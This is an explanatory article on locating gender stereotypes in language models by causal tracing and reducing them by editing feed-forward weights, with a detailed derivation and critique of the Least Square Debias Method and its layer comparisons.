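# Editing feed-forward layers to reduce stereotypes in language models, and whether causal tracing shows where to edit

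## How stereotyped completions are traced and how feed-forward weights are edited

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. They learn grammar and facts from human writing, but they also learn stereotypes, which *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) defines as over-generalized beliefs about a particular group of people. For example, after "The nurse is crying because", a model will often give "she" a much higher probability than "he", though nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's gender.

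Developers can reduce stereotyped completions by training the model further on rebalanced text or human feedback. Newer methods, which come from research on correcting outdated facts, change the weights (the numbers set by training) of only a few feed-forward layers. Several of these methods choose where to edit by causal tracing, a procedure that disturbs the input, restores one internal activation from an undisturbed run, and measures how much of the stereotyped prediction returns. The place where the prediction returns may not be the place where an edit works best.

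### From the prompt to the pronoun

The nurse sentence comes from Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, who studied two models, GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. Both are decoder-only transformers, the predominant design for language models. Such a model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; assume here that each word is one token. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers that serves as the starting value of a running vector at that token. A stack of blocks, 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, updates the running vectors in turn. With $h_i^{l}$ for the running vector at token $i$ after block $l$, the update is a sum:

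$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

The attention output $a_i^{l}$ mixes in information from the running vectors at token $i$ and at earlier tokens, so attention moves information along the sentence. The feed-forward output $m_i^{l}$ depends on the vector at token $i$ alone:

$$m_i^{l} = W_{\text{down}}\;\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{up}}\,x_i^{l}\right)$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is a normalized copy of the running vector. The first matrix maps it to a vector with more entries, typically four times as many, and $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. The second matrix, the down-projection, maps the result back to the original number of entries. After the last block, the model turns the running vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

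Information in such a model flows only from left to right, so the vector at "nurse" depends only on "The nurse". The model predicts the pronoun from the vector at "because", the last prompt token. What the feed-forward layers add at "nurse" can influence the pronoun only if attention later carries it to "because", directly or through the words between. When an occupation word splits into several tokens, the model first has the whole word at the final piece. Most of the experiments focus on this last occupation token.

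### Three runs of one sentence

Causal tracing, also known as activation patching, identifies the intermediate vectors a prediction depends on. In the clean run, researchers feed in the sentence and store every intermediate vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings before the first block, which damages the prediction. The noise usually has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace a chosen vector, such as the running vector at "nurse" after layer 5, with its stored clean value, and compute the remaining steps from there. If the stereotyped prediction comes back, that vector carried something the prediction depends on.

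Cai and colleagues disturbed the embeddings of all the tokens in the sentence and measured the pronoun gap, $G = |P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})|$. Two differences then summarize the runs:

$$\text{total effect} = G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad \text{indirect effect} = G_{\text{restored}} - G_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Some invented numbers show how this works.

| Run | P("she") | P("he") | Pronoun gap |
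|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Corrupted, clean vector restored at "nurse" | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Corrupted, clean vector restored at "crying" | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The total effect is 0.26. Restoring the vector at "nurse" has an indirect effect of 0.12, a little under half the total, and restoring the vector at "crying" has an indirect effect of 0.01. Researchers repeat this for every token and layer, average the indirect effects over many sentences, and plot them as a heat map.

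Because the pronoun gap is an absolute value, it does not show which pronoun the model prefers. A restored run with 0.09 for "she" and 0.25 for "he" would also have a gap of 0.16, and would count as the same recovery even though the preference has flipped. The indirect effects of different places also need not add up to the total effect, since the same information can pass through several vectors on its way to the end of the sentence.

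### From gender bias to facts and back

Tracing of this kind was first used in language-model research to study gender bias. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed it from the statistics of medical trials, where mediation analysis separates a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effects. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, which has its own effect. Vig and colleagues treated a component of GPT-2 as the intermediate step, the role aspirin plays in this example.

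They replaced the occupation with a word that has a gender by definition, rather than adding noise, so "The nurse said that" became "The man said that". In their example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% with "nurse", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set one component to the value it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the component at its "nurse" value.

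The average total effect over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 occupations, ranged from about 97 to 225 in trained GPT-2 models. It was 0.12 in a small GPT-2 with random weights, so the bias comes from training. In sentences with two people and a pronoun, changing ten of the small model's 144 attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention layers) had as much effect as changing all of them. At the occupation word, the individual coordinates of the running vector with the strongest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle of the network. These coordinates combine the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, so their effects can't be attributed to the feed-forward layers alone.

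In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced the effects of feed-forward and attention outputs separately for facts. They used 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Adding noise to only the subject's name cut the average probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.47%. At the subject's last token, restoring the hidden state at layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more than the feed-forward layers.

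Meng and colleagues also tested whether the feed-forward layers mattered at the subject. They restored a running vector as before but froze the later feed-forward outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked nearly as well as before, so the computation in between had to matter. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers look up properties of the subject at its last token and that attention copies the result to the end of the prompt. Not every fact fit this pattern. For the location of "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

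Cai and colleagues carried the noise method back to gender, where the feed-forward effects at the last occupation token appeared in the early layers.

### Several layers at a time

The 6.6 points come from restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive layers together, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. Meng and colleagues used this window because restoring a single output generally had a negligible effect, and Cai and colleagues did the same. A peak at layer 6 therefore means that restoring layers 2 to 11 together brings back much of the prediction. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL and more than a third of GPT-J, so the peak is only a rough guide to which single layer to edit.

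*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared restoring a window of neighbouring feed-forward layers together with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects, using factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, near layer 15. Zhang and Nanda offer two possible reasons for the difference. Restoring a window keeps corrupted information from entering between its layers, and the layers may together perform a computation that none of them performs alone. They recommend trying single layers first.

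Zhang and Nanda's other comparisons matter for stereotypes too, because Vig and colleagues swapped words while Cai and colleagues added noise. On factual prompts, the peak under noise was two to five times as high as the peak under word swaps, and the clear rise around layer 16 was not salient when they swapped one landmark for another. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur with ordinary text. They do not call the noise results illusory, however, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the swaps gave the sharper peak. The results also depend on the unit of measurement. With word swaps, restoring the last subject token had 4.33 times the summed effect of the middle subject tokens when they measured probabilities, but 1.22 times when they measured the difference between the raw scores (logits) of the two candidate answers. The traced location therefore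 depends partly on how the tracing is done, and two studies may disagree about layers simply because they traced differently.

### Rewriting a memory

Editing a feed-forward layer requires some account of what its weights do. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed treating each hidden unit as a memory cell. The first matrix holds a pattern for each cell, and how well the input matches that pattern determines the cell's coefficient. The layer multiplies each cell's stored vector by its coefficient and returns the sum. Recent work still uses this interpretation, for example *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

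Meng and colleagues took a coarser view, which most methods for editing stereotypes follow. They call the whole vector that enters the down-projection the key, $k$, and the vector that comes out the value, $v = W k$, where $W$ is the down-projection matrix. If the keys are perpendicular to each other and have length one, the matrix $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ returns exactly $v_j$ for the key $k_j$, because the dot product of $k_j$ with every other key is zero. Real keys overlap, so a real matrix can only approximate the values, and the editing methods assume that training has found the matrix with the smallest squared error.

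ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method in the same paper, rewrites one association in one layer. For example, it can make the model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris".

1. It runs "Space Needle" through the model after a number of short random texts and averages the vectors that enter the down-projection at the last subject token. The average is the key $k_*$.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
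3. It changes the matrix so that $k_*$ now returns $v_*$, with the least possible disturbance to other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary and covary. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, as required.

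MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stores thousands of associations at once and spreads them over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds, for each association, the running vector that would produce the new answer if it stood at the subject after layer 8. It then goes through the layers from the bottom. Layer 3 receives a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, with fresh activations after each step because every edit alters the inputs of the layers above. Within a layer the update is

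$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ holds the differences between the desired values and the present ones, and $C_0$ is the key statistic again, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the old associations count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the two methods in one scheme: ROME forces the new pair to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimizes the error, which is why it can take a whole batch. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had installed 96.7% of the new answers and left accuracy on unrelated facts at 26.6%, against 27.0% before. ROME, applied one edit after another, managed 21.0% and brought accuracy on unrelated facts down to 0.9%.

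In an edit to reduce a gender stereotype, the key comes from an occupation word and the new value should make "he" and "she" equally likely, whereas a factual edit replaces one answer with another.

### Where an edit acts

A restored activation exists at one token of one sentence. A weight has no such address: the model applies the same down-projection at every token of every text it processes. The effect of a ROME edit on an arbitrary key $k$ follows from the formula above:

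$$\hat W k = W k + s(k)\,(v_* - W k_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edited key has $s = 1$ and receives the full change. A key with $s = 0.1$ receives a tenth of it. Keys with $s$ near zero are almost unaffected, and the method relies on most keys being like this.

The "position" of an edit is therefore only the place where its keys were collected. An edit with keys from "nurse" has its strongest effect wherever a similar vector occurs, including in sentences unrelated to hospitals. "The nurse shark" produces the same key at "nurse" as "The nurse is crying" does, because the model has not yet processed the next word. When Meng and colleagues compared ROME edits across tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL, they likewise varied the token that supplied the key. Keys from the last subject token worked best, and edits carried over to rephrased prompts best around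 layer 18, which they took as confirmation of their tracing.

Spillover also grows as edits accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's answers about neighbouring subjects, which should have stayed the same, steadily got worse as MEMIT made one edit after another. A debiasing method that edits many occupations should be checked for the same damage.

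### Tests of stereotyping

Most of the experiments use four public tests to measure success. WinoBias (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*) consists of sentences that mention people by occupation and contain a pronoun. The task is to work out whom the pronoun refers to. The three systems in the original study scored an average of 21.1 points higher on F1, an accuracy measure, when the answer fitted the stereotype. The Winogender schemas, sometimes written WinoGender (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*), are sets of sentences that differ only in the gender of the pronoun. *WinoPron* (2024) criticizes the schemas for covering only "he" and "she" and for treating "he", "him" and "his" as interchangeable.

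StereoSet covers gender, profession, race and religion. Each item offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option. *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (Öztürk et al., 2023) explains that the unrelated option checks that the model still prefers sensible language. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotyped option to the anti-stereotyped one, and the target is 50. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, covering nine kinds of bias in the United States. It was designed for masked models, which fill in a blank from the words on both sides, but *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that it also works with next-word predictors.

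All four measure a model's outputs, not its internals. Many different internal arrangements could produce a score of 50 on StereoSet, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not try to locate a bias within the network.

### Carrying a stereotype and being the place to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing hardly predicts the success of factual edits. They argue that which activations carry a stereotype and which weights are best to change are separate questions. The structure of the running vector explains how the answers can differ.

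In a simplified network where feed-forward layers 4 to 8 each add one unit of "she" at the word "nurse", and attention copies the total to "because" at layer 15, tracing would identify layers 4 to 8. Subtracting one unit from each of them would remove the stereotype, but so would an edit at layer 12 that subtracts five units whenever the input matches the key for "nurse". An edit at layer 20 would be too late. In this network, the edit has to come before the copying, but it doesn't have to be in the traced layers. Real networks are more complicated because later layers respond to what earlier ones add, so an edit at layer 2 could change what layers 4 to 8 do.

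Hase and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis about facts: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They are unsure, because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters. Meng and colleagues had interpreted the evidence on swapping layers the other way, and conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If Meng and colleagues are right, tracing can at most identify a range of layers, and an editor can choose any layer within it.

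Tracing may still be a good guide to choices other than the layer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it drew attention to the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average with keys from that token. Tracing could therefore help a method choose a token without helping it choose a layer. A successful edit at the traced layer isn't enough to show that tracing helped choose the layer, because the same edit might have worked as well or better elsewhere. Testing this requires making the same edit at several layers, including layers where tracing found little.

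## Editing early layers at the occupation word: the Least Square Debias Method

Cai and colleagues traced gender bias in two models and designed an edit, the Least Square Debias Method (LSDM), for the early feed-forward layers that the tracing had picked out. They applied LSDM to five models. They then made a layer comparison of this kind by repeating the edit in the middle and late layers of three of those models, and took the results as proof that the tracing was correct.

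### What the tracing found

The tracing used 1,000 sentences that mention an occupation and show gender bias. Adding noise to every embedding lowered the pronoun gap by an average of 0.229 in GPT-2 XL and 0.354 in GPT-J. The gap can't be negative with noise, so GPT-J's gap without noise must have averaged at least 0.354. GPT-J's gap averaged only 0.12 to 0.23 on the sentences later used to test the edit. The tracing results therefore come from unusually stereotyped sentences, and milder ones might give different results.

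Cai and colleagues restored feed-forward outputs in windows of ten layers and found high indirect effects in the early layers at the last occupation token. Attention outputs had high effects in the late layers at the last prompt token, and the running vectors had high effects in both places. They called the feed-forward result a significant discovery, but the attention result did not surprise them because those layers are close to the model's output.

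Both effects were stronger in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, some late feed-forward layers also contributed, for example around layer 35 of 48, so early layers alone do not account for the model's bias.

They also repeated the freezing test that Meng and colleagues ran on facts in GPT-J. When they froze the feed-forward outputs in their corrupted state, restoring vectors in the early layers no longer had an effect, but restoring them in the late layers still had most of its effect.

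Cai and colleagues concluded that early feed-forward layers generate the bias while processing the occupation, and that late attention layers carry it to the end of the sentence. The freezing test supports the view that an early vector at "nurse" needs further feed-forward processing before it can affect the pronoun. It is weaker evidence about which layers do that processing, and windows of ten layers can't narrow that down much.

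### Deriving the update

LSDM treats the down-projection as a memory that maps keys to values. Let the columns of $E$ be the keys for occupation words, and the columns of $V^*$ the values that the edited matrix should return for them. Let $P$ hold the keys for everything else. The original matrix $W_0$ returns $W_0P$ for these, and the edit should leave that unchanged. Usually no matrix can meet both demands exactly, so LSDM looks for the matrix $\hat W$ with the smallest total squared error:

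$$\min_{\hat W}\;\left\|\hat W E - V^*\right\|^2 + \left\|\hat W P - W_0 P\right\|^2$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero:

$$(\hat W E - V^*)E^{\top} + (\hat W P - W_0P)P^{\top} = 0$$

Now write $\hat W = W_0 + \Delta$. The second bracket becomes $\Delta P$ and the first becomes $\Delta E + W_0E - V^*$. Collecting the terms that contain $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta\,(EE^{\top} + PP^{\top}) = V^*E^{\top} - W_0EE^{\top}$$

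and therefore

$$\Delta = (V^*E^{\top} - W_0EE^{\top})(EE^{\top} + PP^{\top})^{-1}$$

The first factor equals $(V^* - W_0E)E^{\top}$, the difference between the target and current values multiplied by the transpose of the occupation keys. The second factor reduces the change along directions that many other keys share. This is the same update as MEMIT's in different notation, with $E$ for the new keys and $PP^{\top}$ for the statistic used to protect old associations. LSDM's contribution is its choice of the target values $V^*$.

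Cai and colleagues estimated $PP^{\top}$ from a sample of Wikipedia text, as in MEMIT, but they do not report the constant that sets the weight of the old associations. Meng and colleagues typically use 15,000, and other researchers vary it by model. For example, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses MEMIT with 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a Llama model.

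### Collecting keys and balanced values

Cai and colleagues took 299 occupations from Vig and colleagues' list, 269 stereotyped as male and 30 as female. For each occupation, they gave the model an opening such as "The nurse" and had it write 6,000 continuations at each of four lengths. From each set of 6,000 they kept the 500 with the highest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, and from those the five with the widest pronoun gap. This gave 20 sentences per occupation and 5,980 in all. Selecting for high perplexity is odd because it favours the least natural sentences, and they do not explain the choice.

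They obtained a key and a value from each sentence much as ROME does, but they used the last token of the occupation word and chose a value that makes the two pronouns equally likely at the end of the sentence. If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.40 and "he" 0.10, the target is 0.25 for each, with every other word's probability unchanged.

LSDM in effect stores one correction per occupation, which will be too strong in some sentences and too weak in others. Cai and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. Each sentence begins with the occupation, and later words can't affect the key there, so the 20 nurse sentences have nearly the same key. Their values differ because some sentences need a larger correction than others. A matrix can't return different vectors for the same key, so the least-squares solution approximates their average.

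### A worked example

Take an edit with a single key $e$ of length one, and let $PP^{\top} = 0.25\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Write $r = v^* - W_0e$ for the wanted change. The update is

$$\Delta = r\,e^{\top}\left(ee^{\top} + 0.25\,I\right)^{-1}$$

Multiplying $ee^{\top} + 0.25\,I$ by $e$ gives $1.25\,e$, so the inverse divides $e$ by 1.25, and $\Delta = 0.8\,r\,e^{\top}$. The edited matrix maps the key $e$ to $W_0e + 0.8\,r$, so the edit makes 80% of the wanted change, while ROME would make all of it.

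Suppose another word has a key $k$, also of length one, whose dot product with $e$ is 0.6. Its output changes by $\Delta k = 0.8 \times 0.6\,r = 0.48\,r$, even though the edit was not meant to affect that word.

Entering the same key 20 times, as LSDM nearly does, strengthens both effects. $EE^{\top}$ becomes $20\,ee^{\top}$, so the edited word receives $20/20.25$, or about 99%, of the change, and the other word receives about 59%.

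Whether this spillover is desirable depends on the word. If the edit moves probability from "she" to "he" after "nurse", a similar shift after "midwife" would reduce another stereotype, but after "mother" it would be an error because the word is female by definition. Adding "mother" to $E$ with its present value as the target would reduce this error. In the single-copy example, using both keys gives "nurse" 74% of the change and "mother" 12%. LSDM puts only the 299 occupations into $E$, so it protects a word like "mother" only to the extent that the Wikipedia sample contains similar keys.

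### Spreading the change over layers 3 to 8

Cai and colleagues worried that a large change to a single layer would damage the model, so they spread the edit over layers 3 to 8. They find the balanced value for layer 8 and take $r^*$ to be the difference between that value and the present one. Layer $l$ then has to add

$$\frac{r^*}{8 - l + 1}$$

to its output, as in MEMIT.

This rule works only if the editor measures the remaining difference again after each layer, which MEMIT does. If $r^*$ stays fixed, the contributions add up to almost two and a half times the wanted change:

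| Layer | Contribution if the difference is measured again | Contribution if it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.45 |

The published algorithm calculates $r^*$ only once, before its loop over the layers. In the text, Cai and colleagues mention recalculating only the keys. However, they describe the step as following MEMIT, so their code may also recalculate $r^*$, and the printed algorithm may omit this.

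The definition of $r^*$ is also unclear. One equation measures it from the feed-forward output of layer 8, while the worked example beneath it uses the running vector after layer 8. Only the second version fits the MEMIT scheme, because layers 3 to 7 add their contributions to the running vector, so the difference there shrinks as the edit proceeds. The feed-forward output of layer 8 contains none of those contributions, so under the first version layer 8 would still have to supply nearly the whole change.

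If the edit added 2.45 times the intended change, it would turn a preference for "she" into a preference for "he". The least-squares compromise would prevent this if it cut each layer's contribution to about 40% of what the formula specifies. The results can't show whether the preference reversed, because the pronoun gap measures only the size of the preference, not its direction.

Dividing a change among layers this way may be inefficient even when the shares add up to the right total. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, studied the method for factual edits, using the same six layers of GPT-J and comparable ranges in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3. They replaced one layer's feed-forward output with the output prescribed by the formula for dividing the change, and measured the increase in the probability of the new answer. Replacing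 the output of the last layer in the range, which receives the full change, raised the probability by close to 1. Replacing the first layer's output raised it by less than 0.1 in all three models. A sixth of the change was not meant to work alone, so the first layer's low figure is partly a result of testing each layer separately.

When Li and colleagues searched for a separate value at each layer, every layer in the range came close to 1. For facts, then, editing any one of layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J could work almost equally well. They recommend editing only the first and last layers of the range, each with its own value, which improved four existing methods by an average of 35.59%. They also derived an upper limit on the error from sharing a value across layers. This limit rises with the number of associations in a batch, and LSDM installs 5,980 at once.

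### Results on five models

Cai and colleagues applied LSDM to GPT-J, two Llama models and two Baichuan models, which have 6 to 13 billion parameters. They measured the pronoun gap on WinoGender, on WinoBias, and on a professions dataset that combines the 299 edited occupations with the 17 templates from Vig and colleagues. The table gives the gap in percentage points before and after the edit.

| Model | WinoGender | WinoBias | Professions |
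|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 12.30 → 5.20 | 19.87 → 9.06 | 23.38 → 7.48 |
| Llama-7B | 11.25 → 5.81 | 19.24 → 6.25 | 23.96 → 5.69 |
| Baichuan-7B | 10.09 → 5.34 | 18.94 → 7.18 | 21.14 → 6.42 |
| Llama-13B | 12.96 → 6.29 | 19.24 → 9.64 | 25.50 → 9.80 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 11.48 → 6.07 | 25.53 → 9.03 | 27.78 → 10.58 |

They report an average reduction of 71.4%, but it is unclear how they calculated it. The fifteen reductions in the table average about 59%, and comparing the total gap before and after the edit gives 61%. Even on the professions data, where the edit did best, the average is 67%, and on WinoGender it is 50%.

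The comparison methods each adjusted the same number of parameters as LSDM. Fine-tuning trained the model on the 5,980 sentences with the balanced pronoun probabilities as the target. By the same calculation, it reduced the gap by about 44%, compared with the 40.6% that Cai and colleagues report. LSDM's lead over fine-tuning is about 15 percentage points, half the lead in their averages. LSDM still had the smallest gap in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons, and fine-tuning had the smallest gap in the other, WinoGender with Baichuan2-13B. Cai and colleagues think fine-tuning did worse because the test sentences differ from the training sentences, whereas LSDM acts on the occupation word wherever it appears.

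The other comparison method, counterfactual data augmentation, reduced the gap by about 35%. Its training target swaps the two probabilities, so a sentence with 0.40 for "she" and 0.10 for "he" gets a target of 0.10 and 0.40. The gap in that target is still 0.30. A model that learned the swap perfectly would show no improvement on this measure, so the method's poor result is weak evidence about how well it works when a developer trains on original and swapped sentences together.

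The average could also hide a difference between male-leaning and female-leaning occupations. About nine in ten of the edited occupations lean male, so an edit that pushed every occupation some way towards "she" would lower the average gap while strengthening the stereotype for "nurse". Cai and colleagues do not report the two groups separately.

### Did the edit balance the pronouns or suppress them?

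A model can also lower its pronoun gap by using fewer pronouns. To check for this, Cai and colleagues added up the probabilities of "he" and "she", which a balanced edit should leave unchanged in total. In eleven of the fifteen comparisons, LSDM stayed closer to the original sum than either alternative. In GPT-J on WinoGender, for instance, the sum went from 31.53 to 31.57, while fine-tuning raised it to 39.80.

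Llama-7B on the professions data is an exception. The sum fell by more than a quarter, from 32.15 to 23.43, and LSDM also achieved its largest reduction in the gap here. If both pronouns' probabilities had fallen in proportion, the gap would have dropped from 23.96 to about 17.5 without any rebalancing. The measured gap was 5.69, so most of the reduction comes from rebalancing, but some comes from the model becoming less likely to continue with either pronoun. Fine-tuning left the sum almost unchanged, at 31.89.

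They also had each edited model continue the test sentences and measured the perplexity of the continuations under the original model, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. LSDM's text had the lowest perplexity of the three methods in fourteen of fifteen comparisons. For GPT-J on the professions data, perplexity rose from 17.86 to 18.63 with LSDM and to 22.58 with fine-tuning.

LSDM hardly changed the models' general abilities. The seven tests cover causal reasoning (COPA), inference between sentences (RTE), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA), plausible continuations (HellaSwag), predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA), and everyday physical and social knowledge (PIQA and SIQA). Across five models, LSDM's largest loss on any test was 0.47 points, on LAMBADA with GPT-J. Fine-tuning cut GPT-J's LAMBADA accuracy from 69.07% to 42.85% and its CommonsenseQA accuracy from 56.67%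 to 42.83%.

Some scores rose after the LSDM edit, such as Llama-13B's score on COPA, which went from 65% to 69%. Cai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the Wikipedia sample used to compute $PP^{\top}$ resembles the test texts. Chance is a simpler explanation for COPA. Every COPA score is a whole percentage, which suggests that the test had a hundred questions, so a four-point rise would mean four more correct answers.

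### Words outside the edit

To see whether the edit affects other occupations, they tested ten that Vig and colleagues had classed as neutral and that LSDM had not edited. The unedited models still had pronoun gaps of 11 to 18 points on these words. LSDM reduced these gaps by 31% to 38%, about half the reduction for the edited occupations in the same templates.

This is the same spillover as in the worked example, at a real scale. Cai and colleagues present the result as a sign that LSDM extends to new occupations, but they concede in their limitations section that it works poorly on occupations outside the distribution it was built from.

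The same spillover could harm words that are gendered by definition. If "mother", "king" or "actress" have keys like those of occupations, the edit will push their pronouns towards balance too. None of the tests covers such words. The gender tests all use occupations. The seven capability tests check general knowledge and reasoning, and a model could pass those even if it used the wrong pronoun for "mother".

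The edit may also cause errors when the context makes someone's gender clear. In "My sister is a nurse and", the pronoun should be "she" because of "sister". The preceding words make the key at "nurse" somewhat different from the one in the edit, but it will probably be similar enough to trigger much of the correction, which favours "he". Later attention layers may still pick up "sister" and outweigh the correction. Cai and colleagues found a large fall in stereotyping, but they did not test sentences like this, so their results don't show whether the models still use gender correctly when the text specifies it.

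### Early, middle and late layers

Cai and colleagues compared six-layer edits at early, middle and late layers of GPT-J, Llama-7B and Llama-13B. The early edit used layers 3 to 8 in all three models. The middle edit used layers 13 to 18 in GPT-J and Llama-7B, and 17 to 22 in Llama-13B. The late edit used layers 21 to 26 in GPT-J, 25 to 30 in Llama-7B and 33 to 38 in Llama-13B. The table shows the pronoun gap.

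| Model and test | Unedited | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, WinoGender | 12.30 | 5.20 | 13.56 | 21.04 |
| GPT-J, WinoBias | 19.87 | 9.06 | 12.88 | 28.10 |
| GPT-J, professions | 23.38 | 7.48 | 12.80 | 23.13 |
| Llama-7B, WinoGender | 11.25 | 5.81 | 10.30 | 15.62 |
| Llama-7B, WinoBias | 19.24 | 6.25 | 10.80 | 21.39 |
| Llama-7B, professions | 23.96 | 5.69 | 12.31 | 18.04 |
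| Llama-13B, WinoGender | 12.96 | 6.29 | 10.68 | 23.68 |
| Llama-13B, WinoBias | 19.24 | 9.64 | 11.76 | 29.24 |
| Llama-13B, professions | 25.50 | 9.80 | 10.57 | 13.54 |

The early edit worked best in all nine rows, the middle edit came second, and the late edit came last. On average, the early edit reduced the gap by about 59% and the middle edit by about 32%, while the late edit increased it by about 25%. The margins varied a good deal. For Llama-13B on the professions data, the middle edit was almost as good as the early one, and even the late edit nearly halved the gap.

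A few published figures look like copying errors. GPT-J's capability scores after the middle edit match the unedited model's to two decimal places on all seven tests, which is hardly possible for an edit that cut the professions gap by 45%. The sum of pronoun probabilities for the early edit of Llama-13B on WinoBias is 35.23 in one table and 45.23 in another. Neither apparent error affects the order of the pronoun gaps, but readers can't tell from the capability scores whether the middle edit harmed GPT-J.

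Cai and colleagues present this result, in the section's title, as proof of the tracing. The result fits the tracing, but it would also fit a simpler rule, that edits should change the occupation's vector before attention has copied it to the end of the sentence. Their account of the comparison mentions no change except the layers, so the keys apparently always came from the last occupation token. The late edits end one or two blocks below the top of each model, depending on whether the layer numbers start at zero or one. A change at "nurse" in the last edited layer therefore has at most two attention layers left to carry it to the pronoun. Such an edit would do badly even if the late feed-forward layers held a large part of the bias at the last prompt token.

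The increase in the gap is harder to explain. If the edit's effect had never reached the pronoun, the gap would have stayed the same, as it did with GPT-J on the professions data. On WinoGender, the late edit of GPT-J raised the gap from 12.30 to 21.04. Perhaps the search for a balanced value has to make a very large change at "nurse" when so few layers remain, and the edited matrix then applies parts of this change at other tokens, including the last one. The sum of the two pronoun probabilities rose after the late edit in eight of the nine rows, which would fit a disturbance at the last token, where the model predicts the pronoun. Cai and colleagues do not report the size of the weight changes, so this explanation is a guess.

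A fairer test of the late layers would take its keys from the last prompt token, where an edit can directly affect the predicted pronoun. Editing later layers can reduce gender bias, as Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil showed in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*. They traced the bias mainly to mid-upper feed-forward layers and edited those.

The comparison is also limited because GPT-J is the only model that Cai and colleagues both traced and edited. They report no tracing for Llama or Baichuan, so the results for two of the three models compared can't show that an edit works best where tracing finds the bias. They traced GPT-2 XL but did not edit it, although its late feed-forward contribution would have made it the most informative case.

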